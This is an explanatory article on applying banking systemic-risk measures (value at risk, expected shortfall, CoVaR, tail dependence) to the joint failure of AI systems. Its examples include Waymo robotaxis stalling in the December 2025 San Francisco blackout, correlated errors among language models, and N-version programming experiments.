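# Banking systemic-risk measures applied to the joint failure of AI systems

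## Joint failure of AI systems and the measures banks use for it

Bank supervisors and economists use statistics called systemic-risk measures to estimate how likely many financial institutions are to fail together, how large the loss would be and which institutions would contribute most to it. A few researchers, most of them writing in 2026, have begun to apply these measures to AI systems. They reason that AI systems that share a model, a supplier or a weakness can also fail together, and may do so in rare conditions that routine testing seldom covers.

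### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing (Waymo, 2026) that 829 of its cars had driven in the area at some time between noon and 11 PM.

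Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Occasionally a car also asks a remote human agent to confirm that it may go, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. The first signals failed at noon, and Waymo noticed no particular trouble through the early afternoon. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first public account. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, the answers slowed down, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

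The cars all relied on the same small pool of remote agents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a hearing city supervisors held in March, reports that Waymo had 70 agents for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars even with every agent on shift. During the blackout, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

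SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars in the area. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, where a stop is two minutes or more during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure of more than 1,500 almost certainly comes from counting stops as cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo adds that some were unrelated to dark signals.

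Even the correct total doesn't show how many cars were stopped at the same moment, which mattered most to the fire department. Suppose each stop lasted exactly two minutes. If the 1,593 stops were spread evenly over eleven hours, about five cars would be stopped at any one time. If they all fell in the hour after 5 PM, about 53 would be, though the total and the average would be the same. With longer stops, more cars would be stopped at once in both cases.

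### Failure, alone and together

A failure is an outcome, such as a wrong answer, a harmful action or a two-minute stop, that breaks a criterion fixed in advance. The criterion needs stating because reasonable people will choose different ones. For example, a Waymo car that waits for confirmation is doing what its designers intended, so a test of the driving software might record no failure. Under the commission's two-minute rule, however, it may well have failed.

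The *failure rate* of a system is the share of cases on which it fails. *Joint failure* occurs when several systems fail on the same input, in the same condition or in the same period. The *all-fail rate* is the share of cases on which every system in the pool fails. For example, three systems that each get two of ten questions wrong all have a failure rate of 20%. If they all miss the same two questions, the all-fail rate is also 20%. If the six misses fall on six different questions, it is zero. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes the all-fail rate as β and points out that neither a vote among the models' answers nor a program that picks one model's answer for each question can be right when every model is wrong.

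The all-fail rate is a sensible statistic for three language models but nearly useless for a fleet of 829 cars, because at least one car will be moving even on the worst night. The *failing share*, the fraction of the pool that fails on a given case, gives a fuller description. In the example, when the misses coincide, the failing share is 1 on two questions and 0 on the other eight. When they do not, it is one third on six questions and 0 on the other four. The mean is 20% in both cases, but the distributions differ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) plots such a distribution for 13 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by counting how many models get each question wrong.

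### Common exposure and contagion

*Common exposure* means that systems fail together because they share a model, a data source, a supplier or a weakness. Waymo's cars referred uncertain situations to one group of remote agents, so a single blackout caused many cars to add to that group's load at once, without any car having to disturb another.

*Contagion* means that one system's failure causes another's, usually through outputs, messages or services that pass between them. On a street, a stopped car can also cause another to fail by blocking it, even if the second car has no trouble with the traffic signal. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car might require moving another first.

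In practice the two mechanisms mix. Each request for confirmation also took up an agent's time and lengthened the wait for the next car, so the shared service that exposed the whole fleet to the blackout also spread delay from car to car. Sometimes the mechanism is unknown. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reported that more than 100 cars of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The source is a website of curiosities, though it cites the city's traffic police, and it gives no cause. Common exposure is the better guess because all the cars belonged to one company, but the number of stopped cars is not enough to confirm it.

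Common exposure can be harder to see in software. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes a single model used by hundreds of applications, in areas such as hiring, lending and content moderation, from several models that fail together because they have similar training data or architectures. Both are forms of common exposure. A buyer can discover the first by asking suppliers which model they use, but the second could remain even if every supplier named a different model.

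The cause of a joint failure determines which remedy can work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes this for a fleet of AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions, all built on one foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views. In their analysis, contagion depends on how the agents depend on one another, and an operator can contain it by dividing the fleet into segments. Neither dividing the fleet nor adding agents reduces the loss that comes from the shared model. Only preventing the harmful action or ending the shared dependence reduces it. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, so the result is structural and does not estimate the size of that loss for any real fleet.

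### From single banks to the banking system

Banks have long faced both mechanisms. A default spreads through the contracts between them, and when assets they all hold lose value, they all take losses at once. The older practice nevertheless measured each institution by itself. Huang, Lin and Hong (2022) explain in *Monte-Carlo Estimation of CoVaR* that this works in calm times, when a bank can assume that the others will honour their contracts and will not dump their assets on the market. That assumption fails in a crisis, when the bank needs cash but its counterparties cannot pay and the assets it could sell have fallen in price. Between 2007 and 2009, losses spread from structured investment vehicles, entities set up to hold securities outside the banks' own balance sheets, to commercial banks and then to investment banks and hedge funds. Some of the institutions that defaulted had been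 healthy until then.

Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk back to the bank runs of the 1930s and find it in European policy by 1990. The 2008 crisis turned it from a research topic into a mandate for supervisors. The regulation governing the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Specialists call the examination of one firm *microprudential* and the examination of the whole system *macroprudential*. Hacker and colleagues explain that in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, "systemic risk" is a legal category that depends on a general-purpose model's capabilities and reach, not a statistic of joint failure.

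### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Much of the macroprudential toolkit extends two measures designed for single portfolios. *Value at risk* (VaR), which the bank J.P. Morgan introduced in the early 1990s, is the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability. For a continuous loss X and a confidence level α it is the number that satisfies

Pr{X ≤ VaR<sub>α</sub>(X)} = α,

so that at α = 90% the loss exceeds the value at risk one time in ten. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the cases at or beyond the value at risk.

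The table gives invented losses, in millions of dollars, for three banks in ten equally likely quarters.

| Quarter | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | A + B | A + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 31 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 11 |
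| 10 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 60 | 33 |

With ten outcomes the 90% value at risk is the second-largest loss, since exactly one outcome exceeds it. For Bank A that is 10, and the expected shortfall is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. Banks B and C have the same ten losses in a different order and therefore the same two figures. (Some textbooks leave the boundary case out of the average. With ten outcomes this changes the answer, with many thousands hardly at all.)

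The three banks thus look identical to a supervisor who examines them one at a time, but the pairs differ. A and B suffer their worst losses in the same quarters, and their combined expected shortfall is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40. A and C suffer theirs in different quarters, and their combined expected shortfall is (31 + 33) / 2 = 32. Value at risk ranks the pairs the other way round, at 20 for A and B and 31 for A and C. It depends only on the second-worst quarter, so it would stay at 20 for A and B even if their worst-quarter loss were 600 instead of 60. The banks that fail together look safer on this measure because so much of their combined loss falls in a single quarter. This is a serious defect when studying joint failure, and a good reason to compute expected shortfall as well.

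Neither figure measures how much worse the system fares when a particular bank is in trouble. After the crisis, economists proposed CoVaR for this purpose. It is the value at risk of the whole system given that one member is in distress.

### Translating the terms

To apply any of these measures to AI systems, an analyst has to choose a counterpart for each of its components.

| In banking | For AI systems | What the analyst must decide |
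|---|---|---|
| Bank | AI system or provider | Whether ten applications on one model count as ten members or as one |
| Equity loss | Error or harm | Whether to count failures or to weigh them by severity |
| Market crash | Rare condition | Which conditions to include, and how likely each one is |
| Interbank loan | Dependency between systems | Which outputs, messages and services can carry a failure |

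The second row causes the most trouble in practice. A bank's loss is an amount of money, but a graded answer is usually either right or wrong. If a system fails on 3% of questions and each failure counts as a loss of 1, its value at risk is 0 at the 95% level and 1 at the 99% level, and it can't take any other value at any level. The measure becomes informative only when the analyst aggregates losses, for example by using the share of a pool that fails or the total harm over a month.

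Nagaraj and Lee focus on severity and adapt the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan. A bank multiplies the probability of default by the fraction lost in a default and the amount outstanding, so a $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss has an expected loss of $8,000. They replace these factors with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much a single action can reach. To take invented numbers, if an agent does something harmful in one task out of a thousand, at a cost of $500 for each of the 2,000 customer records it can touch, its expected harm is $1,000 per task. In their view, bank capital, which absorbs losses after they occur, has no analogue here because a reserve of money does not undo an irreversible action. They therefore compute how much containment an agent needs, where a bank would compute how much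 capital to hold.

Experience is the poorest guide to the rare condition. Waymo had been through blackouts before December 2025, and by its own account the practice of asking for confirmation had worked well in the smaller ones. A failure record drawn from those outages would have contained little sign of what happened when a third of San Francisco lost power. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the argument to earthquakes in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). He said that after a mishandled blackout, regulators ought to require some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake.

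## Why average error correlation does not fix the joint failure rate

Records of rare conditions are scarce, but any test that gives several AI systems the same questions yields an *error correlation*. This is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two systems' failure records, with each failure written as 1 and each success as 0. If system i fails at rate p<sub>i</sub>, system j fails at rate p<sub>j</sub>, and both fail on a share p<sub>ij</sub> of the cases, then

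ρ = (p<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>) / √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)).

The error correlation ρ between two systems is their joint failure rate minus the rate expected if they were independent, divided by the product of the standard deviations of their errors. Two systems that each fail 10% of the time, and fail together 3% of the time, have a correlation of (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.22. Independent systems have a correlation of 0, and systems with identical records have a correlation of 1. For a larger pool, an analyst can average ρ over all the pairs, but this average does not determine how often the whole pool fails at once. Two pools with the same average can have all-fail rates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

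### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models, most of them through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

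Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models missed, so both percentages measure how often the wrong answers match, not how often the misses coincide, and neither is an error correlation. Two models could miss exactly the same questions and never choose the same wrong answer, which would give a correlation of 1 and an agreement of 0%. Agreement matters most in a vote, where three models that give the same wrong answer outvote two correct models but would lose if their wrong answers all differed.

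Pairs of models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Had the firms ranked applicants independently, the share would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. Some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the rejections were not necessarily errors and the 20% is not an all-fail rate. Even so, the gap is very large for a pool of nominally different models.

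Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) work in the insurance industry, at Munich RE and Hartford Steam Boiler. Part of their paper, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, covers fine-tuned models, which a developer makes by training an existing general model (a foundation model) further on data for one task. They fine-tuned eight image foundation models on each of four data sets and recorded the error rates. Then they correlated the error rates on one data set with those on another, across the eight models.

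A high value in this test means that a foundation model that does badly on pictures of clothing, for example, also does badly on satellite images. An insurer would want to know this, since one weak foundation model could lower the quality of many products. The test doesn't measure whether two products fail on the same case, because they never receive the same case. Each coefficient is also based on only eight points. Li and colleagues did correlate failures case by case in their other experiments, where the models shared test data, and found that similar algorithms tended to err together.

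Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) come closest to the definition above in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded the programs that failed basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if failures were independent. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected, compared with 72% on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

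Failures seem to be more correlated on edge cases than on ordinary tests, but by much less than the raw similarity scores suggest. The scores averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Each score equals the error correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, and the edge-case suites were about twice as long. If all ten ordinary tests per problem counted, and an average of 20.6 edge cases, the scores correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

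Nogueira and colleagues then combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among three programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which is 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, so their measured similarity was low. Yet most of them made the same mistake: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the layout mattered. A low correlation on one set of tests is therefore weak evidence that systems share no weakness.

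### Three systems and eight cells

Even a perfectly measured correlation does not determine how often all the systems fail together. Suppose that systems A, B and C each fail on 100 of 1,000 cases, and that each pair fails together on 30. Every pair then has the correlation of 0.22 computed above. Let t be the number of cases on which all three fail. A and B fail together on 30 cases, so they fail without C on 30 − t. Of A's 100 failures, t are shared with both other systems and 2(30 − t) with exactly one, so A fails alone on 40 + t. The same holds for B and C.

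| Systems that fail | Cases per 1,000 | If t = 0 | If t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 − t | 790 | 760 |
| A only | 40 + t | 40 | 70 |
| B only | 40 + t | 40 | 70 |
| C only | 40 + t | 40 | 70 |
| A and B only | 30 − t | 30 | 0 |
| A and C only | 30 − t | 30 | 0 |
| B and C only | 30 − t | 30 | 0 |
| A, B and C | t | 0 | 30 |

The only remaining condition is that no cell can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 30. The all-fail rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 3%, and no amount of data on single systems and pairs will narrow that range. Three independent systems with these failure rates would all fail together on 0.1% of cases. The systems in the pool with t = 0 never all fail together, although every pair has a positive correlation.

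Which pool is safer depends on the rule for combining answers, and a majority vote reverses the ranking. The vote fails whenever two or more systems fail, which happens on 90 − 2t cases. It therefore fails on 9% of cases for the pool whose systems never all fail together, and on 3% for the other pool.

### Twenty systems, one correlation, two all-fail rates

With more systems the range widens. Take 20 systems that each fail 5% of the time, and suppose first that they are subject to a *common shock*, an event that makes them all fail at once. It occurs on 1% of cases. On the other 99% the systems fail independently at a rate q, chosen to keep the overall failure rate at 5%:

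0.01 + 0.99q = 0.05, so q = 0.0404.

Any two systems fail together on 0.01 + 0.99q² = 1.16% of cases, and their correlation is (0.0116 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.19. All 20 systems fail together on 1% of cases, because 20 independent failures at rate q almost never coincide.

Now drop the shock and let difficulty vary smoothly. In a *beta-binomial model*, each case has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the 20 systems fail independently with that probability. The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b), and the error correlation is 1 / (a + b + 1). Setting a = 0.2105 and b = 4 gives the same 5% and the same 0.19. The all-fail rate is the average of the twentieth power of the failure probability, which for b = 4 reduces to

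a(a + 1)(a + 2)(a + 3) / [(a + 20)(a + 21)(a + 22)(a + 23)] = 0.0000082,

or about 0.0008%. That is one case in 122,000, where the common shock gave one in 100.

| Event | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| No system fails | 43% | 67% |
| At least 5 of 20 fail | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| At least 10 of 20 fail | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| All 20 fail | 1.0% | 0.0008% |

An analyst who assumes the smooth beta-binomial model when a shock is possible will understate the all-fail rate about 1,200-fold. An analyst who assumes a shock whenever the correlation is 0.19 may overstate it by the same factor. Within a single pool, the direction of the error can also depend on how many systems fail. Failures of a quarter of the systems are about six times as common in the beta-binomial model as in the shock model, so a regulator worried about partial outages would prefer the pool with the shock.

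The average correlation does settle one thing. For n systems with equal failure rates p, the variance of the failing share is

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Both pools therefore have a mean failing share of 5% and a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points. But variance measures overall spread, so pools with the same variance can still differ greatly in their worst cases. In the worst 1% of cases, the average failing share is 100% with the common shock and 61% in the beta-binomial model. Finding out which model is closer to real AI systems requires data, and a study of 67 language models took up an empirical question of this kind.

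### The difficulty function

Software engineers worked out this problem in the 1980s while studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions is meant to mask the faults in any one of them. The method could greatly improve reliability if the versions failed independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why using separate teams is not enough to make failures independent.

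They imagine a whole population of programmers who could write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity function, and later writers call it the *difficulty function*. If a customer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². At any fixed input, then, the two programs do fail independently. Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, the probability that both fail is

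E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative, so the programs fail together more often than independent ones unless all inputs, except perhaps a set with probability zero, are equally difficult. This happens even if the teams never communicate or copy from each other, as long as some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

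The two pools of 20 differ in how difficulty, θ, is distributed across cases. The common shock sets θ to 1 on 1% of cases and to 0.0404 on the rest, while the beta-binomial model draws θ from a smooth curve. If μ is the mean of θ, the error correlation is Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ)), so data on pairs determine only the mean and variance of θ. The all-fail rate of N programs is E[θ<sup>N</sup>], and distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different values of E[θ<sup>20</sup>]. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how joint failure varies from input to input.

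The formula also shows when voting raises the failure rate. Suppose θ is 0.6 on 5% of inputs and zero on all others. A single program fails on 3% of inputs. A majority of three fails on a hard input with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so it fails on 3.24% of all inputs. Adding more programs raises the rate towards 5%, because each program is more likely than not to fail on the hard inputs, which makes a larger majority more likely to be wrong.

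The same mathematics applies to a portfolio of loans. The year replaces the input, and the probability of default in that year's economy replaces θ(x). Loans default independently given the state of the economy, but defaults cluster because bad years raise the probability for every loan. Credit analysts call this a default mixture. Standard choices for the distribution of θ include the beta distribution and the one-factor Gaussian model, in which every loan depends on one shared, normally distributed factor.

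*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a later, more optimistic extension of the model. If a customer requires two teams to use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative. For example, if method A's programs fail on 10% of the inputs in one half of the input space and never in the other, and method B's do the reverse, each method has a failure rate of 5% and their programs never fail together. Popov and Littlewood do not expect negative covariances to be usual. They also call the original model essentially conceptual, because its parameters are hard to estimate.

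### The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repetition

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 results differed from a trusted reference program's.

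The versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Versions written at different universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson attributed none of these faults to flaws in the specification. For instance, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

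Their published counts also show that an error correlation can look small when failures are rare. Averaged over all 351 pairs, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The squared-mean term in Eckhardt and Lee's equation is only 0.5 in a million, so nearly all the joint failure comes from the variance of difficulty. Yet the corresponding error correlation is about 0.02, which many analysts would consider negligible.

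Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 language models wrote a program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 admission tests. Out of a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the joint failures came from one geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

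An average correlation would describe this pool poorly. Only 21 programs failed on any input, and they form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs the correlation is exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs, and in 56 it is zero or negative. The correlation is undefined for the other 918 pairs in the pool, because the formula divides by zero when a program never fails. Averaging only the defined values therefore leaves out the 27 programs that never failed.

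Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, so redundancy helped despite the shared mistake. The reported totals exactly match a pattern in which 18 programs failed together on 419 inputs and two others failed together on another ten. Under that pattern, a group would avoid failure on the 419 inputs only if at least two of its members came from the other 30 programs.

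### The failing share and the strong system

The all-fail rate is zero in both experiments because some versions never failed. It would still be zero if all the other versions failed on every input. The failing share captures the joint failures that the all-fail rate misses. It reached 8 in 27 for the students' programs and, on the pattern just described, 18 in 48 for the agents' programs.

If the pool with the common shock gains a twenty-first system that never fails, the all-fail rate drops from 1% to zero, even though 20 of the 21 systems (95%) still fail during a shock.

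Whether the extra system helps depends on who can use it. A company that sends every question to all 21 systems and can reliably recognise the right answer is safe, and the all-fail rate correctly measures its risk. If 21 hospitals each run one of the systems, the strong one protects only its own hospital's patients. A majority vote among the 21 would also fail if the other twenty gave the same wrong answer.

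## Tail-dependence statistics

The two pools of 20 systems in the previous section had the same error correlation but very different worst cases. Statisticians who study floods, storms and market crashes have measures that leave out the ordinary cases and estimate how often two losses are extreme at the same time.

### The coefficient and its finite version

Let X and Y be two losses, such as the weekly losses on two stocks. Pick a small fraction q, say 5%, and mark the worst 5% of weeks for each stock separately. Then define

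χ(q) = Pr{Y is in its worst fraction q | X is in its worst fraction q}.

The *tail-dependence coefficient* χ, often written λ in finance papers, is the limit of χ(q) as q shrinks to zero. For independent losses χ(q) equals q, so χ is 0. If ranking the weeks by either stock's loss gives the same order, χ(q) is 1 at every q. Multiplying χ(q) by q gives the probability that both losses are in their worst fraction q in the same week. If χ(1%) is 0.3, both losses are in their worst 1% in 0.3% of weeks.

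Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, compare 729 weekly losses on JP Morgan, Citibank and IBM stock between 2000 and 2013. Large losses coincided more often between the two banks than between either bank and IBM.

Because each loss has its own threshold, the coefficient depends only on how the weeks rank, so doubling every loss on one stock does not change it. This helps when comparing a small bank with a large one, but it can mislead for AI systems, because even an excellent system has a worst 1% of days, and those days may be harmless. An analyst should therefore report the failure rates alongside the coefficient.

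Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, explain that ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for tail-dependence statistics because it captures only linear dependence, suits events of moderate size, and changes whenever the variables' individual distributions change. Recomputing it on only the largest losses does not help, because the result varies with the cut-off even if the underlying dependence stays the same.

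### One correlation, two tails

The table gives χ(q) for two pairs of losses, both with a correlation of 0.5. One pair follows a bivariate normal distribution and the other a bivariate t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often.

| Worst fraction q | Independent losses | Normal, correlation 0.5 | t, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
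| 1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the worst 5% the two pairs don't look very different. At the worst 0.1%, the second t loss is extreme about five times as often as the second normal loss, and the gap keeps growing. The limit for a t pair with correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom is

χ = 2 t<sub>ν+1</sub>(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))),

where t<sub>ν+1</sub> is the cumulative distribution function of a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4 the argument is −1.29 and the result 0.253. Cherubini and Neri (2018), in *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks*, list this limit among those for several common models, though their printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the answer would exceed 1.

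A t pair is a normal pair with both members multiplied by the same random factor. The factor is occasionally very large, and then both losses tend to be extreme, even if the normal pair is uncorrelated. With ρ = 0 and 4 degrees of freedom, the tail-dependence coefficient is still 0.076.

Malevergne and Sornette reach a similar conclusion for a stock whose return is β times the market's return plus independent noise. If the market factor is normal, the tail dependence between the stock and the market is zero, however large β is. If the factor and the noise both follow t distributions with ν degrees of freedom, and the noise has scale σ relative to the factor, the coefficient is 1 / (1 + (σ/β)<sup>ν</sup>). This is 1/2 when σ = β, and 1/17 when σ = 2β and ν = 4. Two stocks that share the factor and have equal β and σ have the same coefficient with each other.

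They also class factors with exponential tails as giving a tail-dependence coefficient of zero. However, *Principal Component Copulas for Capital Modeling and Systemic Risk* (Gubbels, Ypma and Oosterlee, 2023) derives a positive coefficient for two losses that combine an exponential-tailed common factor with normal noise. A common factor can therefore produce tail dependence without having a power-law tail, although a normally distributed one can't.

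### Pairs whose dependence fades

The tail-dependence coefficient is zero for independent losses, but also for two jointly normal losses with a correlation of 0.9. Malevergne and Sornette warn that "tail independence", the usual term for a zero coefficient, does not mean that large losses occur independently.

In 1996 the statisticians Ledford and Tawn proposed a second coefficient, η, for the speed at which the dependence fades. They assume that for small q

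Pr{both losses are in their worst fraction q} ≈ L(q) q<sup>1/η</sup>,

where L changes only slowly with q. For independent losses the probability is q², so η = 1/2. If χ is positive, the probability shrinks in proportion to q, so η = 1. For a normal pair with correlation 0.5, η is 0.75 and the probability shrinks roughly like q<sup>4/3</sup>. Each tenfold cut in q then reduces χ(q) to somewhat less than half its value, as in the fall from 0.13 to 0.05 in the table.

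*Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses* (Coles, Heffernan and Tawn, 1999) uses the rescaled version χ̄ = 2η − 1. It is 0 for independent losses, and for a normal pair it equals the correlation, as *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) notes. Poon, Rockinger and Tawn (2001) applied measures of this type to finance in *New Extreme-Value Dependence Measures and Finance Applications*.

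Analysts usually report the two coefficients together. If χ is positive, it measures the strength of the dependence and χ̄ is 1. If χ is zero, χ̄ measures the dependence that remains at finite levels. The division is not exact, since *Modeling spatial extremes using normal mean-variance mixtures* (2021) points to a case with η = 1 and χ = 0.

Confusing the two situations leads to large errors in estimating how often extreme losses coincide. For the normal pair with correlation 0.5, both losses fall in their worst 0.1% about once in 18,500 cases. An analyst who took the zero limit to mean independence would expect this once in a million cases. One who assumed that the 0.24 measured at the worst 5% also held at the worst 0.1% would expect it once in 4,100. Kiriliouk and colleagues call the first simplification, which classical extreme-value theory makes, clearly inadequate. *Dissecting the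 multivariate extremal index and tail dependence* (2017) warns about the overestimate that results from the second.

Choosing a standard distribution often determines the tail dependence before anyone looks at data. Heffernan (2000), in *A directory of coefficients of tail dependence*, calculated the coefficient of tail dependence, η, for a wide range of two-variable distributions and found that many common ones allow little flexibility in the tail.

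### Choosing a threshold

Analysts cannot observe the limit directly, so, as *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) explains, they estimate χ(q) and η at some high threshold and use the result as an approximation. A moderate threshold leaves plenty of data but may be too far from the limit. An estimate of χ(q) = 0.24 at the worst 5% could come from a normal pair whose χ(q) falls to zero in the limit, or from a t pair with a lower correlation and a positive limit. A stricter threshold is closer to the limit but leaves very little data. In 1,000 days, only ten are in a system's worst 1%. The normal pair in the table would share 1.3 of those days on average and the t pair 2.9, so a count of two is consistent with both.

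As a precaution, analysts usually plot χ(q) over a range of thresholds to see whether it levels off or keeps falling. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes a program that draws such plots with approximate standard errors. The plot is least reliable at its extreme end, which matters most for the limit. Bad days also come in runs, and ten bad days in one long outage are closer to one observation than to ten. Gubbels and colleagues adjust stock returns for recent volatility before they count extremes.

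Another approach is to fit a model to most of the data and calculate the coefficient from it. Malevergne and Sornette did this for daily stock returns from 1962 to 2000, using the factor model above. Their predictions agreed well with how often stocks fell sharply during the market's ten largest losses, which they had left out when fitting the model, though the crash of October 1987 seemed to be an outlier. The method gains precision by assuming that ordinary and extreme days follow the same model, which is least likely to hold in a crash.

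For many purposes, an operator needs only χ(q). An operator concerned with the worst day in a hundred, for example, can estimate χ(1%) without using the limit. The limit matters when the operator wants to extrapolate to events rarer than any in the data.

### A right-or-wrong record has no tail

These statistics assume that losses vary continuously, as Kiriliouk and colleagues state at the outset, but an AI system's failure record usually contains only 0s and 1s. A system that fails on 100 of 1,000 questions has 100 equal losses, so it has no worst 1% of questions. For the earlier pair of systems that each fail on 10% of cases and together on 3%, χ(10%) is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, and there is no stricter threshold to try. Chen uses the term "co-failure tail" for the all-fail rate in such records.

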